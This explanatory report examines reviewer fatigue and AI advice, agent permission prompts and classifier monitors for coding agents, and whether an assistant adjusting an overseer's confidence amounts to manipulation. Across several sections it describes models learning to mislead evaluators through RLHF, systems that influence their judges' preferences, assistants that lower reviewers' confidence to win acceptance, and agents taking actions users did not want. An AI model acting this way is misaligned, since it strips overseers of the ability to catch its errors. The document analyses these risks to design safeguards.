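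Suppose the reviewer in the running example adopts the AI's answer whenever they see it. Early in the shift, seeing it would raise their chance of error from 15% to 20%, so its value is −5 points and the system should hide it. Late in the shift, seeing it would lower their chance of error from 25% to 20%, so the system should show it. Final accuracy is 82.5%, the same as when the system switches the decision-maker, but the reviewer sees every case and can still object, though showing the answer preserves oversight only if they sometimes reject it.

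In two user studies, letting the system choose when to show information worked at least as well as letting participants ask for it. The advantage varied between tasks, possibly because people were less willing to follow a prediction that appeared automatically than one they had requested.

Giacchetta and colleagues estimate the value for an average person and do not include fatigue, so a version for long shifts would need the same measurements of changing accuracy that learning to defer needs. Their method also assumes that information affects only the case on which it appears, but the income experiment gives reason to doubt this.

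## Would rearranging the work do more than changing the advice?

Some ways of rearranging the work would probably do more than changing the advice. A second person who judges each case independently catches errors that the first person missed, whether or not anyone's confidence has drifted. The order of the cases seems to matter much less. In a trial of 1.2 million women, having one of two mammogram readers work through the list in reverse order made no difference to how many cancers they found. The evidence on breaks is mixed. People who approve an AI agent's actions get a great many requests, but asking them less often means relying on something else to identify the dangerous actions.

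Rearranging the work is attractive mainly because nobody needs to know who has drifted. Advice that responds to drift helps a reviewer who has slipped but harms one who has not, and a system can seldom tell them apart within a shift. Suppose a fresh colleague with 85% accuracy takes over halfway through the reviewer's queue. Accuracy on the late cases would be ten points higher if the original reviewer would have slipped from 85% to 75%, and no lower if the reviewer would have stayed at 85%. A person still checks every case, and nobody has to manipulate the reviewer's confidence. The drawbacks are the staffing and handovers this requires.

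### Reordering the cases

If earlier decisions distort later ones, a system could look for an order that keeps the distortion small. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, began with 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers on applications to a graduate programme. The longer a reviewer had gone without accepting anyone, the less likely they were to accept the next applicant (a correlation of −0.25).

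Their system has three parts. A classifier predicts the right answer for each item from its contents alone, so the order of the items cannot affect its predictions. A recurrent neural network learns to predict the person's next decision from the classifier's predictions and the person's earlier decisions. The network's memory serves as an estimate of how strongly those earlier decisions are influencing the person. A third program uses this estimate to choose the next item, and it learns by trial and error which choices keep the influence low.

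Experimenting on real applicants would have been unethical, so Echterhoff and colleagues recruited 90 online workers, who read product reviews and said whether each product interested them. An answer counted as right if it matched the reviewer's star rating. Answers matched about seven percentage points more often when the system chose the order than when the order was random. Simply alternating favourable and unfavourable reviews raised the match rate by three points.

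This is weak evidence about expert judgement. Someone who dislikes romance novels isn't making a mistake by passing over a five-star one. Each sequence also contained only 10 to 50 of the 436 reviews, so the system may have picked clearer ones.

The correlation is a doubtful measure of bias too. Suppose half of all reviewers accept 50% of applicants and the other half accept 10%, and no decision influences any other. Over long sequences, the correlation for the whole group would still be −0.22, because strict reviewers have longer runs of rejections and are also more likely to reject the next applicant.

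Echterhoff and colleagues also tried correcting the admissions decisions afterwards, by mixing in the classifier's answer when a reviewer had gone a long time without accepting anyone. This raised agreement with the admissions committee by about two points. But the classifier had learnt from the committee's decisions, so mixing in its answers could raise agreement even if no reviewer was biased. The researchers suggest that a workplace could instead use the method to flag decisions for a second look.

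Reordering would do little about confidence leak. In the earlier example, a long run of easy cases left confidence about three points too high. Alternating easy and hard cases would only reduce the error to about two points. Confidence would be too low on the easy cases, because each follows a hard one, and too high on the hard cases.

Many queues also contain too few positives to alternate with negatives. For example, fewer than one in a hundred women screened for breast cancer turn out to have it. If a system did alternate likely positives with likely negatives, a reviewer who noticed the pattern could guess the classifier's answer, so the order would become hidden advice.

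### Reading the list backwards

English screening centres have two people read each woman's mammograms. If both tire towards the end of the same list, the last women on it get two tired readers. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested opposite reading orders as a remedy, in a randomised trial with 360 readers at 46 centres. Software assigned each of 37,688 batches, typically of about 35 women, to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. In some same-order batches both readers went backwards, so that a reader going backwards could not tell which group the batch was in.

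| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers found | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In the trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (2014), the researchers hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women. The 95% confidence interval ran from one fewer per 5,000 to one more per 2,500, so the trial was large enough to show that the hoped-for gain was unlikely.

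The simplest explanation is that there was no decline to counteract, since readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first. The trial had practical flaws, but they probably don't explain the result. About 13% of women in the opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as planned. At 30 of the centres, second readers could look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that hid it.

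Reversing the order would achieve little even if readers did decline. Suppose two reviewers are each wrong on 15% of cases in the first half of a list and 25% in the second, and their errors are independent. If they work in the same order, both are wrong on 2.25% of the early cases and 6.25% of the late ones, or 4.25% on average. In opposite orders, both are wrong on 3.75% throughout. The gain is half a percentage point, and in general it is

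(b − a)² / 2

where *a* and *b* are the early and late error rates. Because the difference is squared, a small decline leaves almost nothing to gain. With the Norwegian radiologists' fall in sensitivity from 88.6% to 84.8%, opposite orders would save fewer than one cancer in every thousand.

### A second reviewer

In the same example, a single reviewer is wrong on 20% of cases, so adding a second reviewer prevents far more errors than changing the order they work in. Real reviewers share more errors than this example assumes, but second readers still find cancers that the first missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two people read without seeing each other's decisions. First readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reading therefore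 found 13% more cancers and caused 530 more false alarms.

Those extra false alarms are avoidable if someone settles the disagreements. In the English programme, a third reader or a group does this, in a step called arbitration. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* reports that among 315,395 women who had attended before, first readers wanted to recall 3.90% and second readers 3.61%, but the centres recalled 3.01% after arbitration.

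A workplace that already uses an AI could save labour by bringing in a colleague only when the reviewer and the AI disagree. In the reviewer example, they disagree in 35 cases out of 100 late in the shift. The table assumes that everyone's errors are independent and that the colleague doesn't know who gave which answer.

| Late in the shift, per 100 cases | Final answers right | Extra human decisions |
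|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides | 75 | 0 |
| The AI decides | 80 | 0 |
| An equally tired colleague settles disagreements | 86 | 35 |
| A fresh colleague settles disagreements | 90 | 35 |

Even a tired colleague would help more than any of the four messages considered earlier, none of which raised the late-shift reviewer's accuracy above 80%. Overlapping errors would reduce the gain, and the colleague would never see the cases where the reviewer and the AI are wrong together. The arrangement uses extra labour to improve accuracy early in the shift as well as late, so it isn't really a cure for drift, but it works without anyone measuring drift.

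### Breaks, batches and rotation

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend that breast screening readers work without interruption for as long as they choose, up to 200 cases. They argue against adopting regular breaks like those that regulations require every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. In their later analysis of the trial's records, readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of healthy women in the first 30 cases of the day, but only 3.5% between the 91st and 200th. In the first 30 cases after a break of at least 20 minutes, readers wrongly recalled 4.3%, so a break partly undid the improvement.

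Readers chose when to stop, so these records cannot show how a compulsory break would affect a struggling reader. But they do weaken the case for handing over to a fresh colleague in this job, because fresh readers raise more false alarms.

*Take a break* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 breast screeners who each read 40 three-dimensional mammograms, which took an average of 106 minutes. The 21 who had a break reported less fatigue than the 24 who did not (33% against 44%). But it was a cohort study, and people who feel less tired are not always more accurate, as the earlier test of trainee doctors after a night shift suggests.

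Pace may matter more than session length, as it did in the small study of 22 baggage screeners described earlier. The screeners also felt more engaged when they could choose when to stop. Slowing the queue and letting workers decide when to take breaks would fit these results better than a fixed timetable.

Rotating people between tasks has less direct support. It could relieve boredom, but switching between two tasks can miscalibrate people's confidence in both. Changing people's tasks between shifts rather than during them would avoid this.

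### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent working through a task in many steps may ask permission before it runs a command, deletes a file or sends a message. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people approve 93% of such requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Rejection rates by type of request are more informative. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans but 3% of its requests to take a single action. They may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it's unsafe, but they are evidently reading the plans.

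Anthropic also reported a direct test. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not change with session length.

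This fall is much steeper than anything in the studies of mammogram readers or telephone nurses. It may be partly an artefact, since testers who clicked through requests without reading them would have reached 50 sooner. They were also working on a test project, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting its agent run without interruption. Still, a catch rate of 17% at the start of a session is poor, so fatigue cannot be the whole problem.

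Habits also change over months. According to a Blockchain News report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each step to supervising more generally, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

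People who are careful in one part of the job may not be careful in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents gave such approvals more often. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so even careful code review would miss it. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

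### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these habits are a predictable result of how companies design agents. The overseer has to follow a fast stream of plans, commands and explanations while doing their own work. Most requests are routine, so people learn to judge them quickly and then struggle to slow down and think carefully when an unusual one appears. As the agent takes over more of the work, they also lose practice at the skills they would need to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared to step in as machines do more.

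Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they have not measured it. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careful checking even less likely.

Their remedies fall to two groups. Developers could have the agent:

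- ask for the overseer's own view before it shows its recommendation
- pose a question at a risky step, such as what evidence would change the overseer's mind
- collect related actions so that the overseer can review them together
- check automatically whatever needs no human judgement.

Employers could schedule breaks and rotations, divide long tasks among several people, and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors, stop rewarding volume, and make sure the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotations and audits do not depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, so they can work even when that judgement is failing.

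Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to assess, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The evidence for their remedies is uneven. Physicians who had to answer before the AI did were no better when it failed, and the evidence from mammography for compulsory breaks is weak. Practice without AI addresses the loss of skill over months, which a break within a shift could not repair.

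### Asking less often

If people stop reading because there are too many requests, the natural response is to send fewer. Each request might then get more attention, but more actions would go ahead unseen. Suppose that a person catches a share *m* of dangerous actions when asked about everything, and a larger share *f* when asked about only a few. If those few include a share *s* of all the dangerous actions, then asking less often catches more of them only if

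s × f > m

If Anthropic's early and late figures are a rough guide, *f* is 17% and *m* is 5%, so the selection must include at least 29% of the dangerous actions. Choosing one request in five at random would fall short, but even a crude filter could do better. The gain is small in absolute terms, though, because even with a perfect filter the person would still miss 83% of the dangerous actions.

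The formula also assumes that people pay more attention when they see fewer requests, and in one experiment they did not. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another left the review to a model, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

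The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. People who were asked about every action blocked about 60%, and the model blocked about 54%. The rules themselves let few of these actions through. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and when asked, they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Eighteen actions may be too few to cause fatigue, so fewer requests might still help in a long session.

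Some users turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. Nobody knows how many sessions passed without harm, so these numbers do not give the risk of either practice.

### Who judges the stakes?

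A more careful approach is to sort actions by their stakes and show the overseer only the serious ones. But then a fixed rule or another AI has to decide which actions are serious, and the overseer never sees the ones it wrongly lets through.

Fixed rules are easy to inspect but often too broad. Approving a command to run a setup script looks routine, but it permits whatever the script contains. Anthropic found that almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that automatically approves some commands. For 5% of users the rule covered every command, and for another 43% it covered programs such as Python that can do almost anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices widen what the agent may do without the user noticing. A rule that checks one action at a time would also miss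 harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with actions that are each acceptable but together produce a forbidden result.

An AI can take more of the context into account. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely, and sends most other actions to the classifier, which is also a Claude model. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In an early test, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that automated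 checks are better than constant approval requests, but notes that the later version still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

People who review every request also make mistakes. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed in that study, the testers stopped six. Having a person review every request as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. That result applies to people clicking through requests in the middle of other work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

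It is often easier to tell whether an action can be undone than whether it is harmful. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission requests show whether the action can be undone. When Wu and colleagues asked respondents what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* decides what to check based on who is affected. He uses auto mode for all his own coding, but checks each review the agent writes of a colleague's code.

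A workplace could also have someone examine a random sample of the actions the filter let through. This should be a separate task, with time to investigate, because people who see such actions among dozens of routine requests rarely stop them.

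## When does correcting confidence become manipulation?

Correcting a reviewer's confidence becomes manipulation when the correction works by going unnoticed, gives them a false idea of their own reliability, or makes disagreeing with the AI burdensome. An accurate record that the reviewer can inspect does none of these. Many messages are harder to judge because a remark that corrects a tired reviewer's overconfidence late in the shift can mislead the same reviewer earlier. The source also matters because the assistant giving the feedback may be the system the reviewer has to check.

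### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The entry begins with ten everyday tactics, including making a person distrust their own judgement so that they will rely on yours, which is often called gaslighting.

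Bypassing reason, taken literally, would cover little besides hypnosis and subliminal messages, so many philosophers who favour this account use the phrase to mean influence that people don't notice. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Rewriting company summaries to restore an expert's confidence, as Takayanagi and colleagues propose, would count as manipulation if nobody told the expert. A message reminding the reviewer that they have worked for six hours would not, because they can see it and judge it for themselves. This account doesn't easily explain why people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they notice them.

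On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. This is easy to apply to confidence, because an employer can compare how reliable a person thinks they are with their results. Suppose a message lowers a reviewer's confidence from 85% to 75%. It gives them a false belief early in the shift, when they are right 85% of the time, but corrects one late in the shift, when they are right 75% of the time. Similarly, reassurance helps a reviewer who has begun to doubt good judgements but misleads one whose judgements have become worse.

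An assistant usually cannot tell which of these reviewers it is dealing with. Philosophers disagree about whether the state of mind must be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. A warning based on an honest but mistaken estimate of the reviewer's accuracy is manipulation if the facts count, but not if only the manipulator's opinion does. Michael Klenk proposes instead that manipulators are negligent, because they use whatever method works without caring whether it gives the other person good reasons. His proposal suits software trained to win acceptance, because such software needs no opinion about the reviewer. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential but argues that it fails.

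Pressure means making refusal harder or more unpleasant without going as far as coercion. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. An assistant could put similar pressure on a reviewer by asking "Are you sure?" after every override and never after an acceptance, or by demanding a written reason for disagreement when agreement takes one click. The reviewer can see these tactics and is told nothing false, but may give in while feeling as sure as before. A quota of overrides would instead pressure the reviewer to disagree. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works through it.

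Others doubt that any definition will cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying which feature of an influence prompted the complaint, then asking whether that feature is a problem. This approach is practical in a workplace, where people can investigate whether a message was hidden, false or coercive without first defining manipulation.

### An adviser with a stake in the answer

When an AI assistant advises a radiologist to take a break, its developer may gain a good deal if she then agrees with the assistant more often and acceptance counts as success. A colleague who gave her the same advice would gain little from her agreement. The developer's conflict of interest resembles that of a company under audit that gets to decide how confident its auditor should be.

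In the reviewer example, suppose the reviewer feels 85% sure all day and overrides the AI whenever they disagree. An assistant that lowered the reviewer's confidence below the AI's 80% would make them defer every time.

| Per 100 cases | Early, left alone | Early, always defers | Late, left alone | Late, always defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers matching the AI's | 71 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
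| Final answers right | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| AI errors caught, out of 20 | 17 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Lowering the reviewer's confidence leads to 29 more acceptances per hundred cases early in the shift and 35 more late. Training that rewards acceptance therefore favours lowering confidence throughout the shift, even though this reduces accuracy early on and improves it only late.

If the two halves of the shift are equally long, average accuracy is 80% whether or not the assistant interferes. A manager who looked only at accuracy would see no harm, and one who looked at acceptance would see it rise from 68% to 100%. But with interference, the reviewer would catch none of the AI's 20 errors, down from an average of 16.

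Training that rewarded accurate final decisions would favour lowering the reviewer's confidence only in the second half, which would give 82.5% accuracy overall. That is a better incentive, but the reviewer would still catch none of the AI's errors late in the shift.

### What happens when training rewards approval

Manipulation can arise without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly, but people can rate wrong answers highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how far human approval can diverge from correctness.

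The researchers asked 35 people to check a model's answers to questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers, and the evaluators had three minutes to decide on each. Another ten people, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. For the passages, the researchers tried two kinds of training, one based on general ratings of chatbots and the other on ratings of this task.

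| Task and training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Passages, task ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy hardly changed in any of the three tests. After a model was trained on task ratings, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. The last column covers only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in accuracy cannot explain the increase.

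The training also made evaluators more often feel sure that a wrong output was right. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged people from answering "50%".

The models were small by today's standards, the evaluators had limited time, and the training used automated stand-ins for human approval. The experiment gives good reason to distrust approval as a measure of success. But it concerned people's confidence in the model's work, and did not test whether such training would lead an assistant to undermine reviewers' confidence in themselves.

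*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that the people giving approval and the usual measurements may both miss a problem. Wu secretly swapped people's stated preferences between pieces of text, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, so asking reviewers whether an assistant has influenced them may reveal little. Wu also tested 15 language models as replacement judges. They detected nearly every swap when they could see their earlier reasoning, but missed more than half when they could not.

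Wu then corrupted half of the preference data used to train a reward model, the component that predicts which outputs people will prefer. Choosing outputs by its scores worked no better than choosing at random, but the scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only the scores would have seen steady progress.

Approval ratings can also depend on when someone gives them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in the PRISM dataset received ratings across the entire scale, and warns that the order of items can affect scores. It recommends having people rate some items twice and randomising the order. Without such checks, a model trained on ratings from people whose standards drift over a session could learn to exploit the drift.

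### Rewarding a system that can change its judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. Most training methods assume that people's standards stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead let each reward depend on the person's current state of mind, θ, which can include beliefs, preferences and emotions, and they let the system's actions change θ. Leaving out the state of the outside world, the total reward over *H* steps is

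R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … + R(a_H, θ_H)

where *a* is the system's action at each step. The system can earn more by choosing better actions, or by moving the person into a state where they approve more readily.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first showing at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later showing at +100. Showing them at every step for H steps earns a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2). If H is greater than 2, the system does best by converting Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

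Judging every action by Bob's initial preferences removes this incentive, but if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system starts, it will keep feeding them to him. Similarly, if a reviewer arrives overconfident, an assistant judged by the reviewer's initial standards would have no reason to correct that overconfidence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for the system. Each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. Changing how far ahead the system plans helps only partly, because a shorter horizon can remove some incentives to influence people and create others.

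They also observe that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome, so we cannot tell from the mathematics alone whether influence is legitimate. In the reviewer example, too, a ten-point fall in confidence may lead the reviewer to accept the AI's advice at either end of the shift, but the fall is justified at only one end.

Confidence is easier to check than preferences. There may be no fact about which of Bob's tastes is correct, but seeded cases can show whether a reviewer's confidence matches their accuracy. A developer could reward the AI for that match instead of for getting its advice accepted. The developer would have to measure the match using the reviewer's first answers, so that copying the AI earned no credit.

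### Three rules for influencing an overseer

People who agree that an assistant should not manipulate its overseer may still disagree about what it should be allowed to do. One possible rule forbids any influence on the overseer's confidence. Another permits only accurate feedback that the overseer knows about, and a third allows anything that improves decisions. These rules lead to different conclusions in the following cases.

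| What the assistant does | No influence | Accurate, disclosed feedback | Better outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the reviewer's full record at fixed times | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if it helps |
| Shows only the bad parts of a true record | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if the reviewer has slipped |
| Gives a true warning only before overrides | Forbidden | Allowed if the reviewer knows the timing rule | Allowed when most overrides are wrong |
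| Falsely praises a reviewer who has lost confidence for no good reason | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The case for banning an assistant from influencing its overseer's confidence is that the overseer is useful because they are independent, and that a total ban is easier to enforce than a distinction between good and bad influence. But an assistant cannot fully comply, because people's confidence tends to move towards any confidence the AI displays. Some defenders of nudges (subtle, non-coercive ways of steering people's choices) argue that if influence is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival off the train to make him late for a job interview.

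A more realistic ban would cover only messages meant to change the reviewer's confidence, and would allow those that change it as a side effect. Suppose a reliable record shows that the reviewer's accuracy has slipped from 85% to 75%, but they still feel 85% sure. If the ban stops the AI from telling them, they will get five fewer answers right per hundred than if it had.

Allowing accurate, disclosed feedback avoids that loss, but true feedback can still be dishonest. Suppose the reviewer stays 85% accurate all day and the system scores them on batches of ten seeded cases. They will get seven or fewer right in about 18% of batches by chance. If the assistant reports only those batches, every report will be true, but the reported scores will average 67%. If the reviewer took these scores as typical, they would start deferring to an AI that is less accurate than they are. The rule therefore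 has to cover which results the assistant reports and when, as well as whether they are true.

A true warning that people make more mistakes late in a shift is harder to judge when it appears only as the reviewer is about to override the AI. This timing looks like a trick because the warning can only push the reviewer towards acceptance. It also has a reasonable defence. Late in the shift, the reviewer is wrong in 20 of their 35 disagreements with the AI and in only 5 of their 65 agreements, so the warning targets most of their mistakes. However, those five agreements contain AI errors that nobody else will catch, and the warning never prompts the reviewer to check them again.

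Alan Strudler describes manipulation as influence that works only because the person is unaware of how it works. One way to test a warning against this definition is to tell the reviewer the timing rule and the reason for it. If the warning still helps after the explanation, it passes.

Allowing anything that improves outcomes is appealing in medicine, because patients care more about a correct diagnosis than about how the radiologist became sure of it. Overstating an AI's confidence has raised accuracy in some experiments. If a reviewer has lost confidence for no good reason, false praise could also stop them from deferring too often.

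But the employer can justify the praise only if it knows that the reviewer is still right 85% of the time, and in that case it can show them the true figure. A lie has an advantage only if people respond better to exaggeration than to the truth. Even then, the employer has to account for the AI errors that the reviewer would have caught and the chance of noticing that the AI has stopped working. An assistant trained on short-term accuracy would ignore both.

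Good results may not settle the moral question either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. The manipulation may be justified on balance, but an honest way of helping her would have been better. An honest alternative usually exists with an overseer. The overseer may also have to answer for the decision, which makes it unfair to steer them by means they would reject.

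Accurate, disclosed feedback is therefore the most defensible of the three, provided that the same standard applies to its timing.

### Safeguards

Before the shift starts, reviewers must be told what the system records, when it will comment on their performance and what it is designed to change. Disclosure protects them from hidden influence but not from pressure, because people can sometimes recognise an attempt to influence them and still be unable to resist it.

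The system should also be able to correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. Checking its feedback against later results would test this better than counting warnings and reassurances, because honest feedback will mostly lower confidence if most reviewers are overconfident. Reviewers who are told they are right about 75% of the time should go on to get about 75% of seeded cases right. A system that lowered everyone's confidence to get its advice accepted would fail this check, because its reviewers would do better than they had been told.

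A separate monitor would reduce the conflict of interest. Whoever scores the reviewer should gain nothing when the reviewer accepts the assistant's advice, and the assistant should have no access to the reviewer's confidence ratings or hours worked, so that it can't use them to time its messages. The monitor would need a log of every message the assistant displayed, when it appeared, and whether the reviewer was about to disagree. Formal separation isn't enough if one company sells both the assistant and the monitor, because that company still has a reason to make the assistant look good.

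Keeping individual records from managers removes another source of pressure. If a manager can see every override that turned out to be wrong, but nobody hears about the AI errors a reviewer accepted, accepting the AI's advice becomes the safe choice for the reviewer. The monitoring would then encourage the over-reliance it was meant to detect. But secrecy could also let a reviewer who has become dangerously inaccurate carry on unnoticed. An employer could receive figures for the whole group and learn about an individual only when their results fall below a threshold that everyone knew in advance. Those results would need to cover enough seeded cases to keep false alarms rare.

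### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act already bans some forms of manipulation and emotion recognition at work, but its rules on human oversight will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 5 has prohibited harmful manipulation since 2 February 2025. The ban applies when someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must substantially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can fall on someone other than the person manipulated, so a patient's missed cancer could count even if the radiologist was unharmed.

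The ban does not require anyone to intend the manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they exploit training on human feedback. The Commission also cites a consumer-law ruling by the EU's highest court that accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a distorting way. That reasoning could apply to a true but selective record of a reviewer's mistakes.

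However, the European Commission wants regulators to read the bans narrowly. It excludes minor influences, and also incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A two-point shift in confidence would probably fall outside the bans, but talking radiologists out of correct diagnoses might not. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment and that the guidelines are not binding. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

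Article 5 also bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains, fatigue counts as a physical state rather than an emotion, so the ban does not stop an employer from using AI to detect that a reviewer is tired.

Confidence is harder to classify. The Commission interprets "emotion" broadly, and its examples of banned practices include measuring employees' boredom or anxiety. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which include typing rhythm, eye movements, heartbeats and EEG recordings. An employer who used these to guess how sure a reviewer felt would take a legal risk. Asking reviewers to rate their confidence, or scoring them on seeded cases, involves no biometric data.

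The exceptions restrict what an employer can do with the results. A call centre may use emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results don't reach human resources and can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion. The safety exception covers risks to life and health, not property, and an employer who monitors workers' concentration around dangerous machines may not use the data to judge their performance.

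Data protection law applies even when the AI Act permits the monitoring. A reviewer's ratings, response times and seeded-case scores are personal data if the employer can link them to the reviewer, so the employer needs a lawful basis and a defined purpose for collecting them. The Commission also says that employers must consult workers about such technology in line with employment law, and individual countries may protect workers more strictly.

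Article 14 covers oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), and disregard or override the output in any situation. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

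Article 14 does not mention under-reliance, fatigue or the overseer's confidence in themselves. If an assistant persuades a reviewer to doubt their own judgment whenever they disagree with it, the reviewer still has a working override button. The provider might argue that the button is sufficient, but Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and a reviewer who never uses the button is not overseeing it effectively.

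These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national arrangements were not ready. The new dates, listed in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which may include diagnostic software. The Omnibus also weakened employers' duty to train staff. Employers previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they must take measures to support its development.

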